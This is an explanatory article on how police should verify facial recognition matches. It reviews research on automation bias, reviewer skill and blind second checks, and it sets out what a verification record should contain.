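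In the first experiment, the researchers told students to ignore the labels. The students rejected 69% of mismatched faces when the label was right and 61% when it wrongly read "same". In the second, the researchers told students to check each pair carefully because some labels would be wrong. Their accuracy on mismatches still fell from 70% when the label was right to 48% when it was wrong. The warning, which is roughly what a training slide on automation bias provides, did not prevent this drop.

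In the third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann first built up students' trust by removing all wrong labels from the first two-thirds of the task and telling students after each early answer whether it was correct. When wrong labels then appeared, students were 39 percentage points less accurate on mismatches with wrong labels than on those with right labels. The size of this drop is uncertain because each student saw only one wrongly labelled mismatch in the final part. A reviewer whose system has been right for weeks may be in a similar position to these students.

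Fysh and Bindemann suggested that labels cause this effect by drawing attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues replied that distracted people should become worse at telling matching faces from non-matching ones, which their volunteers did not. Howard and colleagues' explanation is better supported, but only for labels that people had no particular reason to believe. Students who had learned to trust the labels might well have looked less closely at the faces.

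*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) compared ratings of faces with and without surgical masks and found that the software's decision swayed people more when masks hid part of the face. If the same holds for blur and bad lighting, reviewers will rely most on the software when the probe image is poor, which is also when the software makes more mistakes.

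### When a reviewer makes the result worse

Following the software is often a good strategy because it is usually right. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) truthfully told 129 participants that a simulated system would be right 92.3% of the time. The participants judged 78 pairs of faces, each shown for two, five or ten seconds. They gave their own answer, saw the system's, and then made a final decision.

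Participants' accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% with the system's help, but they would have scored 92.3% by copying its answer every time. They fell short because they overruled correct answers and failed to correct wrong ones. Hua and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the system was always right, and participants still didn't reach 100%.

On the six pairs that the system got wrong, seeing its answer made people less accurate than they had been alone. When participants had been guessing, they switched to the system's answer on 33% of the pairs it got wrong and 30% of those it got right. When they had felt certain, they switched on 6.7% in both cases. People switched less often when they felt certain, but there is little sign that they could tell when the system was wrong.

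Time pressure had a less clear effect. People with two seconds to look were less accurate on their own and changed their answers more often than people with ten. When the system was wrong, seeing its answer reduced accuracy by about 44% in relative terms with two seconds, 45% with five and 31% with ten. These differences were not statistically significant, and each time limit included only two system errors. An earlier version of the experiment, with easier faces, also found no significant effect of time pressure on reliance. Time pressure may make people accept more of the system's errors, but this study doesn't establish that.

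The faces also disappeared before the system's answer came up, so participants couldn't look again, as a reviewer at a desk can when she disagrees with the software. It would be useful to know how much a second look helps.

Given these results, removing the reviewer would be reasonable if the aim were to get the most answers right on average. But the reason for having a human check is to catch the software's false matches, and a reviewer who copies the software catches none of them. Before an arrest, it can be worth losing some true matches to stop a false one. The trade-off may be different at a turnstile, where a wrong rejection means a queue and a wrong acceptance does little harm.

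People and software can do better together if neither sees the other's answer first. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) took 73 people's ratings of 84 pairs of faces and averaged each person's ratings with the software's scores. The participants included forensic examiners and students. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a random pair showing the same person is rated more alike than a random pair showing different people, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is perfect.

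The software alone scored 0.947. Averaging its scores with each person's ratings raised the mean to 0.962, but about a quarter of these pairings did worse than the software alone, and the worst scored 0.874. People somewhat less accurate than the software could still improve the result because they made different mistakes, but those who scored more than 0.092 below it usually made the result worse. When Phillips and colleagues used the software's score alone in those cases, the mean rose to 0.969.

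An agency can't copy this cut-off, because it was about twice as large (0.188) in a second test with other people, faces and software. The researchers also chose each cut-off on the same data they used to measure the gain, which tends to make the gain look bigger than it would be with new faces. The software in the main test dates from 2015, and fewer people would come close enough to a current product's accuracy to improve its results.

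In the partnership tests, the software's scores ranged from low to high, so they helped to separate matching pairs from non-matching ones. But every face on a candidate list is there because it scored well. Averaging the reviewer's rating with that score would add little, and could push a doubtful match towards acceptance.

### Passport staff with candidate lists

People who compare faces for a living are not always better at it than anyone else. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with the people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. On tests with photographs alone, they did no better than students or the general public.

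The next year, some of the same researchers tested the task that most resembles a police search. The Australian Passport Office runs each applicant's photograph against its existing passports to find people who already hold one under another name. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) used lists of eight candidate faces from this search, which covered more than a million images. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant in a list or decide that the applicant wasn't there.

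| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

The review staff checked an average of 60 such lists a day in their normal work. They averaged eight years in the job, but those with more experience were no more accurate. The staff scored 48%. Half of the lists did not contain the applicant, so answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%. That would have caught no fraud, though, while the staff did find some of the applicants.

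Ageing caused part of the difficulty. The older photographs of adults were nearly ten years old on average, and in a first experiment with students, accuracy was lower for children (39%) than for adults (45%). But people also made many mistakes on lists without the applicant, where ageing could not have made them miss the right face. White and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the size of the database, which allowed the software to find many lookalikes.

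The examiners picked the wrong face much less often than everyone else did, but they missed the applicant about as often. Avoiding wrong picks is the more valuable skill for police work, because a wrong pick can lead to an arrest. With only seven examiners, the size of their advantage is uncertain.

In real passport work, the applicant is rarely on the list. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one application in 400 is fraudulent, and laboratory studies show that people miss rare cases more often than common ones. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues found in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) that software can help with this. Software can also bias the people it helps.

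The lists in the passport experiment showed no similarity scores. Many police systems display these scores, and they can affect the choice between candidates. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) gave participants a probe face and three candidates, none of whom was the right person. Both similarity scores and information about a candidate's criminal record swayed participants' judgement of which face looked most like the probe.

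### Experience, training and talent

In 2018, a team led by Phillips gave 20 difficult pairs of faces to 184 people. They tested 57 forensic facial examiners, 30 facial reviewers with less specialised work and 13 *super-recognisers*, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. For comparison, they also tested 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students. The facial specialists and super-recognisers were more accurate than the novices. On an accuracy measure where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, the best of four algorithms scored 0.958 and the median for all the people was 0.815, according to a 2025 paper by Phillips and colleagues.

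At the time, this suggested that the best software had become as good as the best people. Software now finds the right person more often, but Edakoth and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which newer algorithms also made human review harder. An examiner's score on a general face test is therefore now a weaker predictor of how many of a current product's errors that examiner would catch.

In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), Towler, Dunn and colleagues compared super-recognisers with examiners on the passport task's candidate lists. The seven super-recognisers got 76% of the lists right, examiners 69% and students 46%. With so few people, the gap between super-recognisers and examiners was too small to show that either group is better.

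Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that forensic facial examiners used the whole seven-point scale, while super-recognisers' answers clustered at high confidence. Examiners also agreed with one another more. An organisation that acts only on confident matches would get more of them from super-recognisers, but a measured answer such as "probably" is more useful to a detective who has to decide how much other evidence she needs.

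The effect of training is less clear. Examiners receive a lot of it, but they may also have started with more talent or stayed in the job because they were good at it. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which beginners improved after learning to concentrate on particular facial features. According to White and colleagues, other methods have failed, including some that professional guidelines recommended. Feedback on right and wrong answers has helped in several studies, but most reviewers are rarely told whether the person they confirmed was the right one.

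A certificate or ten years on the job is therefore poor evidence that someone can catch false matches. Individual scores in the passport experiment ranged from 20% to 85%, a much wider gap than that between the groups' averages. The people in most of these studies had nothing at stake, so a reviewer who is held accountable for mistakes might behave differently.

### Fingerprint examiners and the top of the list

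Fingerprint examiners have to learn to read ridges, because nobody is born with that ability. An examiner compares a *latent print*, a mark left by accident at a scene, with prints taken from known people. The examiner can identify the mark as a known person's, exclude that person, or call the comparison inconclusive.

Examiners tend to avoid false identifications and miss more true ones as a result. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* describes a test in which 226 examiners made 12,279 decisions about palm marks. They wrongly identified someone in 0.7% of the relevant decisions and wrongly excluded the right person in 9.5%. These error rates are far lower than those for faces, but the examiners were specialists and could decline to decide.

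The rates may not hold for marks that go through a database search, because large databases contain close lookalikes of fingerprints as well as of faces. For this reason, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, took their comparison prints from searches of the FBI's national system. Tests with such prints are closer to current practice than tests with prints that a researcher picked by hand. The study had 156 examiners, each with 100 pairs of images, according to To and Cuellar (2026) in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*.

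The order of search results can also cause errors. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim slipped 3,680 candidate lists of 15 prints each (55,200 comparisons in all) into the normal casework of 23 examiners. Some lists contained the matching print, and the researchers varied its position.

The right print's position in the list changed how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. Examiners were more likely to identify a wrong print near the top of the list, and sometimes did so even though the right one was further down. They were doing their everyday work, so an artificial laboratory task can't explain these errors.

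Rank is therefore a hint from the software, much like a "same person" label, and reviewers see it even if the system hides the scores. An organisation can remove the hint by shuffling the list, but reviewers then have to give every candidate the same attention, which takes longer. White and colleagues shuffled the faces in their passport experiment, so the ranking caused none of the staff's mistakes. A system that lists its highest-scoring candidate first could lead to more mistakes.

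## Choosing the checkers and keeping two checks separate

A second reviewer who knows what the first one decided has a hint, even if the candidate list is shuffled. Suppose reviewers are as accurate as Edakoth and colleagues' untrained volunteers and 30% of the candidates are true matches. If one reviewer works alone, 42% of the matches she confirms will be false. A second, independent reviewer cuts this to 19%, but one who copies the first reviewer half the time cuts it only to 35%.

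### Who should compare the faces

In the United States, much of the guidance comes from two linked groups. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG) publishes methods and training recommendations for people who compare faces. FISWG supports the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), which NIST administers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. Edakoth and colleagues note that FISWG defines a "facial reviewer" as someone who judges the candidate lists that software produces. OSAC's draft *Guide for Role Based Training in Facial Comparison* (2021) distinguishes this role from two others.

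| Role | Typical task | Minimum level of skill | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial assessor | Quick comparison at a checkpoint or in the street | Competency, if the assessor uses face recognition | Rare |
| Facial reviewer | Judging a candidate list to produce a lead | Proficiency | Optional |
| Facial examiner | Full comparison, often for court | Proficiency | Recommended |

The last column comes from OSAC's separate guide to comparison methods. "Competency" means that someone has shown they have the necessary skills before working alone, and "proficiency" means that the organisation keeps testing them afterwards. The person who compares Peter Hale's licence with the still image from the bank is a facial reviewer, so OSAC would let the police force decide whether to do a second check, which is less strict than the EU's two-person rule.

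NIST lists the training guide as still under development. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites a 2023 audit by the US Government Accountability Office. The audit found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained staff at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

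*Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* reports that training alone does not guarantee accuracy and that people are poor judges of their own ability. An organisation therefore shouldn't choose checkers based only on their claim that they never forget a face. OSAC recommends an aptitude test before someone is hired or trained, followed by supervised casework and regular tests.

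*Super‐recognizers*, a research review, estimates that choosing only people who score at least one standard deviation above the mean on a test, roughly the top sixth, would cut errors from 25% to 17%. This assumes a correlation of 0.5 between test scores and accuracy at work. A cut-off of two standard deviations would reduce errors further, but only two or three of every 100 applicants would pass. Even well-chosen reviewers would therefore make many mistakes, which is a reason to have a second reviewer.

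### Judging the probe before seeing a candidate

Face examiners use a four-step method also common in fingerprint work: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification, or *ACE-V*. During analysis, the reviewer decides whether the probe is good enough to compare. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022) lists the main factors to check, including resolution, lighting, focus, face angle and anything covering part of the face.

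The reviewer can accept the probe, reject it or accept it for a limited purpose. If a scarf covers the man's mouth and chin, for example, his ears may be enough to rule Hale out but not to support a match. A strict standard loses leads, while a lenient one produces more lookalikes and gives the reviewer less detail to tell them apart. Whatever the standard, she should apply it before the search, because seeing a promising candidate gives her a reason to decide that the image is good enough.

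She should also describe the face in the probe before she sees any candidates. Suppose the image from the bank shows a dark smudge on the man's left cheek. From that image alone, she might write "mark or image fault, can't tell". If Hale's licence photograph shows a scar in that place, she will be tempted to see the smudge as a scar and count it as a point of agreement. If she does, her earlier note will show that she changed her mind.

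This is the idea behind *linear sequential unmasking*, a forensic procedure in which the examiner documents the trace from the scene before seeing the known person's sample. An expanded version covers other information too. As Stewart and Kukucka summarise it, decision-makers should avoid information that is irrelevant to the decision, and should minimise, delay and document their exposure to relevant information that could bias them.

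This takes time, however. A full feature-by-feature comparison in Denmark takes half a day, according to Biometric Update's *Danish forensic procedure addresses subjectivity in face biometrics investigations*. No police force could spend that long on each of 50 candidates. But the reviewer needs to describe the probe only once per search, so a short description is practical even when the full comparison is not.

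### What reviewers should see

Reviewers need the two images and the date of each, because a face can change between photographs. In an example from OSAC's *Standard Guide for Image Comparison Conclusions/Opinions* (2021), two photographs show similar faces, but only one has a scar. If the photograph with the scar is years newer, the person could have acquired the scar in between, and OSAC treats the pair as supporting a match. If the dates are unknown, OSAC treats the same difference as evidence against a match.

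Most of the other information on a typical screen can wait.

| Information | When to show it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the images | From the start | Explain changes such as scars and ageing |
| Similarity score | After the reviewer has recorded a conclusion | Useful evidence, but can sway the reviewer |
| Rank | After the reviewer has recorded a conclusion | Repeats the information in the score |
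| Name | After both reviewers have finished | Does not help to compare faces |
| Criminal record and case details | Only to the detective | Bear on who committed the crime, not on whether the faces match |

There is a stronger case for hiding a candidate's criminal record than for hiding the score. Stewart and Kukucka gave 149 online participants two simulated searches, each with three innocent candidates. In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the top score as most similar to the probe (4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 and 3.2 for the others). But when they had to name the culprit, they chose each of the three about equally often.

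In the other search, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having convictions for similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time and one as a US Coast Guard veteran. Among participants who named a culprit, 51% chose the man with the convictions, 26% the prisoner and 23% the veteran.

The two searches aren't directly comparable, because one used photographs of White men and the other photographs of Black men, and most participants were White. Participants had also paid little attention, and only 14% made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had just read. Still, case details can also sway professionals. Stewart and Kukucka cite an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

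The detective needs some of this information. If Hale was in prison on the day of the fraud, he wasn't at the bank, however much he looks like the man in the still. But the reviewer has a different question to answer, which is how closely the faces match. If Hale's record influences the reviewer's judgment of the resemblance, and the detective then weighs the record alongside the match, the same fact is counted twice.

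A better argument for showing the score is that the software is often more accurate than the reviewer. Stewart and Kukucka describe a compromise in which the reviewer records a conclusion, sees the score and may then change her answer, as long as the system keeps both answers. The score can still influence her, but a supervisor can see how often it does.

### Comparing the faces

OSAC recommends *morphological analysis*, which means comparing faces feature by feature, using details such as the shape of the ears and nostrils and any scars or moles. Reviewers should describe what they see and avoid labels such as "round face" or "Roman nose", because people apply them differently. They may overlay the two images as an aid if both have the same viewpoint, but not as a method on its own. OSAC rules out measuring distances and angles on the face because the results are inconsistent and can mislead.

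OSAC does not recognise an overall impression of the face as a method, although it accepts that super-recognisers are as accurate as trained examiners. This makes sense if someone may later challenge the result. Hale's lawyer can dispute a claim that the ear lobes have the same shape, but "it looked like him" gives the lawyer little to dispute. An organisation that employs super-recognisers should still ask them to note the features that support their answer.

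Reviewers can look at all the candidate faces together or one at a time. A reviewer who sees them together may choose the closest resemblance even if the right person isn't there. Stewart and Kukucka draw on eyewitness lineup research to recommend showing candidates one at a time and reminding reviewers that the culprit may be absent. DHS, DOJ and OSTP advise police to review the top candidates before focusing on one. A reviewer can follow both recommendations by recording a conclusion for each candidate in turn before going back to any of them.

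### A scale with room for doubt

If the form offers only "match" and "no match", a reviewer who can't tell has to guess. OSAC proposes five conclusions:

- **Exclusion:** at least one difference that can't be explained if the images show the same person
- **Support for exclusion:** the differences outweigh the similarities
- **Inconclusive:** the evidence fits both possibilities equally well
- **Support for common source:** the similarities outweigh the differences
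- **Strong support for common source:** the similarities far outweigh the differences

The scale has "exclusion" at the bottom but no "identification" at the top, because one clear difference can show that two people are different, but however many similarities they share, someone else might look the same. OSAC therefore bars practitioners from claiming certainty or putting a number on how sure they are. The Danish procedure uses seven levels, from −3 to +3, with zero for inconclusive.

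An organisation also has to decide which levels count as a confirmation. Accepting "support for common source" will let through more true matches, but also more false ones, than requiring strong support. Two reviewers can't usefully confirm a match if one thinks "confirmed" means "worth investigating" and the other thinks it means "almost certainly him". "Inconclusive" should never count as a confirmation, and managers shouldn't penalise reviewers for using it, or the reviewers will start to guess.

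### What a second reviewer adds

The last step of ACE-V is verification, which OSAC defines as a "review or independent analysis" of another examiner's opinion. These are two different checks, because a colleague who reads the first reviewer's notes and agrees with them has reviewed the opinion without independently analysing the faces.

The difference can be calculated. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts a false match with probability *p*, and their errors have a correlation *r*. At *r* = 0, knowing that one reviewer made a mistake doesn't help to predict whether the other did. At *r* = 1, they always make the same mistakes. The probability that both accept a false match is:

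*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

*r* can be read as the probability that the second reviewer copies the first one's answer instead of judging independently. Both reviewers then accept a false match with probability *r* · *p* + (1 − *r*) · *p*², which is the same formula rearranged.

The volunteers' error rate in Edakoth and colleagues' strictest band was *p* = 0.21. At that rate, two independent reviewers would both accept 4.4% of false matches. If the reviewers' errors were correlated at *r* = 0.5, they would both accept 12.7%, nearly three times as many.

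Suppose a police unit reviews 1,000 candidates, of which 300 are true matches and 700 are false. If each reviewer recognises 67% of the true matches, as the volunteers did, and the same correlation applies to true matches, the results are:

| | One reviewer | Two reviewers, *r* = 0 | Two reviewers, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches confirmed | 147 | 31 | 89 |
| True matches confirmed | 201 | 135 | 168 |
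| True matches lost | 99 | 165 | 132 |
| Share of confirmed matches that are false | 42% | 19% | 35% |

Independent review prevents 116 more false confirmations than a single reviewer does, but it also loses 66 more true matches. This tradeoff is probably worthwhile if police may arrest a person after a match is confirmed. If they only look for further evidence before doing anything that affects that person, they may prefer to keep the extra leads.

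These percentages are illustrative. They are based on untrained volunteers and the hardest false matches in the experiment, so trained reviewers should do better. Poor images from a bank camera would make their task harder, though. The benefit of independence doesn't depend on the exact figures, because at any error rate, a higher correlation between the two checks' errors means more false matches pass both.

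Assessing the second reviewer requires counting the true matches they reject as well as the false matches they let through. A reviewer who tossed a coin for every candidate would cut the false confirmations from 147 to about 74 but would also halve the true ones, so 42% of the confirmed matches would still be false.

### Why reviewers make the same mistakes

A blind second check removes copying, which is one cause of correlated errors. But hiding the first answer may not be enough, because a unit will usually save time by sending the second reviewer only the matches that the first one confirmed (348 candidates instead of 1,000 in the example). The second reviewer then knows the first one's answer in every case, even though the screen doesn't show it.

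The unit can prevent this by mixing in candidates that the first reviewer rejected. With 348 confirmed and 348 rejected candidates, the mix would give the second reviewer no clue to the first reviewer's decisions, but her work would double. If the unit added only 100 rejected candidates, she could assume that the first reviewer had confirmed every candidate and be right 78% of the time. Checking the rejected candidates also shows how many true matches the first reviewer is missing.

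Reviewers also make the same mistakes because some pairs of faces fool almost everyone. Suppose half of the false matches are easy and nobody accepts them, while each reviewer accepts 42% of the other half. The average is still 21%, but two reviewers who never see each other's answers would both accept 8.8% of all false matches, instead of the 4.4% expected if their errors were independent. That is a correlation of 0.27. The calculation for independent reviewers is therefore a best case that a real unit shouldn't expect to reach.

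Choosing reviewers who work in different ways might reduce this overlap. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* combined answers from two or three super-recognisers, forensic examiners and computer models. One reason was that research in other fields had found that groups gain most when their members use different strategies. A super-recogniser and an examiner may therefore make a better pair than two people from the same training course.

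### Experiments with pairs and crews

Two people comparing faces together are usually more accurate than one person alone. Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, asked students to judge pairs of faces alone or with a partner. Partners discussed each pair of faces and agreed on an answer. They did better than students working alone and also better than students who gave their answers to an experimenter in the room, so company alone didn't explain the improvement.

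A pair might do well only because the weaker partner follows the stronger one. To test this, Dowsett and Burton compared each pair's joint score with the better partner's earlier score alone. On a standard test, the pairs scored 93.9% and the better partners 90.6%, which was not a significant difference. On harder faces, the pairs scored significantly higher, with 86.7% compared to 80.6%. Practice may have raised the pairs' scores, because everyone worked alone first. But the better partner's first score probably included some luck, which would make the pairs' advantage look smaller than it was.

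These results support using two people, but they don't support letting them discuss the match before they decide. The students had no software result to agree with, and half of the pairs on each test were true matches. Dowsett and Burton also warn that people in groups sometimes try to fit in by giving answers they don't believe. According to Phillips and colleagues, averaging two people's independent ratings improves accuracy about as much as letting them talk, so an organisation that keeps the reviewers apart gets a similar benefit and has two separate answers on record.

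Phillips and colleagues also calculated the results for all 2,628 possible pairs of their 73 participants. The more the two people differed in accuracy, the less they gained from combining their ratings (a correlation of −0.74). When the gap was large enough, the pair did worse than its better member alone. Pairing people at random was far less effective than choosing the pairs to get the best overall result. Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, note that some people score 100% on standard tests while others do little better than chance. A unit that adds an untested colleague as its second reviewer may therefore gain very little.

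When a strong and a weak reviewer disagree, however, their average rating can still favour a match, whereas a rule requiring two confirmations lets either of them reject it. Under that rule, a weak second reviewer can't add false confirmations but can reject many true matches.

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues reported in 2000 that two-person crews in a simulated flight task were as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong automated instruction and to miss a problem the system had failed to report. Flying is very different from comparing faces, and the experiment did not test blind checks because the crews worked together. The result is still a reason to doubt that a second person at the same screen will catch what the first one missed.

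Working together is useful for training. In Dowsett and Burton's experiments, weaker students became more accurate when working alone after they had worked with a stronger partner, and researchers at the University of Lincoln found that the improvement lasted after a delay. A unit could therefore have reviewers discuss old cases but check new ones separately.

### When the reviewers disagree

If one reviewer supports a match to Hale and the other finds the images inconclusive, the unit can drop the match, ask a third person or let the two discuss it. The choice has a large effect on the number of errors. For the same 1,000 candidates and fully independent reviewers, the results would be:

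| Rule | False matches confirmed | True matches confirmed | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two reviewers must confirm | 31 | 135 | 19% |
| A third reviewer decides when two disagree | 80 | 224 | 26% |
| All three reviewers must confirm | 6 | 90 | 7% |

Using a third reviewer as a tie-breaker produces fewer false matches and more true ones than using one reviewer alone. But it lets through more than twice as many false matches as stopping after a disagreement. False matches would rise further if a supervisor went on to a fourth or fifth reviewer until a second one confirmed the match. The unit should therefore set the number of reviewers in advance and count every answer, including rejections.

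IDEMIA (2025), a company that sells face recognition software, recommends the strictest of these rules for police investigations. In its procedure, another expert repeats the search, two others do a blind review, and investigators receive a positive result only if all three agree. The repeated search can reveal a mistake in how the first operator prepared the image, but it doesn't test the match independently, because the same software searching the same database for the same face will normally return the same lookalike. The rule would lose 210 of the 300 true matches in the example, so it suits cases in which a false match would be very serious.

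Discussion can help if one reviewer has noticed something that the other missed, such as a mole hidden in shadow. The reviewers should confer only after both have recorded their conclusions, and the original answers should stay on file. Otherwise, when a junior reviewer defers to a senior one, their agreement will look independent. A reviewer has good reason to change an answer if the discussion turns up a visible feature they overlooked, but not merely because the other reviewer has more experience.

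### Releasing the result

The detective needs to know how strong the match is and what the reviewers didn't check, and "confirmed" alone gives her neither. A more useful result would read: "Two reviewers independently found support for common source. They did not check the name on the licence or any other evidence." A standard warning like the Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's is not enough, because it is the same for weak and strong matches.

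The wording shouldn't make the second review sound like new evidence from another source, because both reviewers looked at the same two images. If Hale closely resembles the fraudster, ten reviewers could all wrongly agree on the match.

### Live alerts

Suppose a camera in a shopping street compares passers-by with a watchlist and flags one as a wanted man. An officer may have 20 seconds to check the match before the man disappears into a station. OSAC calls this kind of check an assessment. It is the least rigorous type of comparison, and people often don't document it and rarely verify it.

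Much of the desk procedure is impossible here. The officer can't describe the probe before seeing the candidate, because both arrive together. The system can hide the similarity score, but the alert itself works like a "same person" label. The officer has no time for a feature-by-feature comparison, so the unit has to set the quality standard and threshold in advance.

A blind second check is still possible. The system can send the two images to two people at the same moment, hide each answer from the other person and drop the alert unless both confirm in time. This takes no extra time if both are at their screens, but it needs a second person on duty. The police will also miss more of the people they are looking for, because two independent reviewers with the volunteers' accuracy would both recognise only 45% of the true matches.

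Even two reviewers may not be enough if true matches are rare. If only 30 of 1,000 alerts are correct, two independent reviewers with the same error rates would confirm about 43 false matches and 13 true ones, so about three in four of the people the police approached would have been wrongly matched.

The officer in the street can check more than a desk reviewer can, for example by asking the man for identification or taking his fingerprints. But she isn't an independent second reviewer if the control room has told her that he is wanted. She can also be wrong even when she sees him in person, as White and colleagues found with passport officers. The police could require one confirmation before politely questioning him and two before searching or arresting him. In the EU, even the question might count as an action under the two-person rule, so a force would need a legal exemption to work this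 way.

### What "separately verified" has to mean

The AI Act doesn't define how separate the two checks must be. If the second check is to provide real protection, "separately" has to mean more than two people signing the same form. In practice, it requires five things:

- Both reviewers compare the images themselves, without seeing each other's conclusions, notes or markings.
- Each records a conclusion before seeing the score or talking to the other.
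- The second reviewer can't infer the first answer from the fact that the case has arrived.
- Both have passed a test of face comparison and can reject a match without a supervisor's permission.
- The organisation decides in advance what counts as a confirmation and what happens if the reviewers disagree.

Software can mostly handle the first two, since it can hold back one reviewer's answer until the other has saved hers. The third takes more staff time because someone has to review rejected cases as well. The fourth may be hardest for a small police force, which may have only one person who can pass the test. It could send the images to a reviewer at another force, who would also be less likely to know the detective or hear about the case informally.

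## What the record should contain and how to protect it

If reviewers work apart and never see each other's answers, no single person can later explain how the police arrived at a name, so the verification record has to show it. In a New Jersey murder case, an officer reported that a face search had revealed a "positive match" for Tybear Miles. The state Supreme Court's opinion in *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026) describes printouts from what appeared to be two searches, each with ten possible matches. Photographs of Miles filled the first five places in one, but he ranked eighth in the other. The State Police found no record of a request, and the public defender's office called it "very unclear" where the results had come from.

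### A field for each step

A full record follows the search from the request to the outcome.

| Field | What to record | Who supplies it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Case number, offence, requester's name and agency, time | Person | Ties the search to a real investigation |
| Purpose | Whom the police want to identify, and why they need a search | Person | Helps a supervisor spot improper searches |
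| Probe | Original file, its source and date, its quality | Both | Shows what the reviewers had to work with |
| Edits | Every edited copy, each step, the copy searched | Software, if it does the editing | Edits can change the candidates |
| Database | Name, date of the copy searched, size, any filters | Software | Shows who could have appeared on the list |
| Software | Vendor, version, threshold, maximum list length | Software | Lets an expert look up the right error rates |
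| Candidate list | Each candidate's record number, rank, score and photograph | Software | Shows the alternatives |
| Reviewers | Identity, training and test status that day, authority to reject | Software, from staff files | Shows whether they were qualified |
| View | What each reviewer's screen displayed, and when | Software | Shows whether the checks were independent |
| Decisions | Each conclusion, its time and the reasons | Both | Lets someone else test the reasoning |
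| Disagreements | Every conflicting answer and the rule that settled it | Both | Keeps doubts visible |
| Release | Exact wording, recipients, time | Both | Shows whom to tell if the match is wrong |
| Outcome | Other evidence, arrest, charge, correction | Person | Shows whether the match was right |

### The request, the image and the list

People may leave a field blank or enter something too vague to be useful. FORTHE's *‘This Doesn’t Look Good’*, a news report on police audit logs in Long Beach, California, counted at least 1,016 face searches that officers had not properly documented. In 141 searches, they left both the case number and the reason blank. In another 161, they left out the case number and gave only "Suspect ID" as the reason. Software can block a search that lacks a valid case number, but it can't verify that the stated reason is true, so a supervisor still has to read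 some of the entries.

The source of the probe matters because it limits what a match can show. In the Miles case, an informant watched street footage and gave police the Instagram name of a man in it. The officer then searched with that account's profile picture, not an image from the street. A correct match would therefore show whose face was on the account, but not that the same man was in the footage.

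Edits need their own field because police can change a probe substantially before they search with it. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Policy* (2026) reproduces a FISWG guide to editing, which covers changes ranging from cropping and rotating to creating missing facial features or mirroring half of a face. The guide warns that edits can produce different candidates and can make a search worse. Suppose a technician replaced the shadowed left side of the bank robber's face with a mirror image of the right. A reviewer who then found that Peter Hale's left cheek matched would be comparing it with a reversed copy of the robber's right cheek.

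The guide therefore tells police to keep the original untouched, save every edited copy regardless of the search results, and compare candidates only with the original. Indiana also requires analysts to note the date and time of each change.

The database field should include a date because licensing offices add and replace photographs every day. An expert who repeats the search six months later may get a different list even with the same software. The record should also list any filters, because if an operator limits the search to men under 40 and the culprit is 43, the software can return only innocent people.

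The record should keep the whole candidate list, with scores, and not just the name the reviewers chose. A second candidate who scored almost as well as Hale is a possible suspect. The record needs that candidate's photograph as the reviewers saw it, since the one on file may change if he renews his licence before the trial.

### The reviewers and their answers

The record has to give the reviewer's training status on the day of the check, because a certificate from June doesn't show whether she was qualified in March. The software can copy this status from staff files if someone keeps them up to date.

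The record should state what each reviewer could see, because nothing else distinguishes a blind second check from a colleague's approval. Few forms have a field for this. Under Indiana's policy, an analyst who finds a likely candidate submits the original probe and her results for peer review. The second check is therefore not blind, but a record that reads "two analysts agreed" would not show that the second analyst saw the first one's results.

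Reviewers should write their reasons when they decide, and name visible features. An answer such as "consistent facial features" would fit almost any candidate.

Records can easily lose disagreements between reviewers. The New York City Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2026) policy requires a visual comparison, peer review and a supervisor's approval. If opinions differ, the supervisor directs staff to continue looking for a possible match, but that instruction does not mention keeping both opinions. A file could therefore end with an approved match and no record of the person who had rejected it.

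The outcome field is the hardest to complete because the answer may arrive months later from another office. A conviction alone is weak evidence that the match was correct, since a person can plead guilty to something he did not do. The detective should record the evidence that settled the question, such as fingerprints or a hospital admission record, and write "unknown" if nothing did.

### What a person has to write

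Software can record what it received, calculated and displayed, but people have to record why the detective wanted the search, which features persuaded the reviewer and what happened to Hale afterwards. If the system offers a ready-made sentence for the reviewer's reasons, most reviewers will probably accept it, and the field won't show what they actually noticed.

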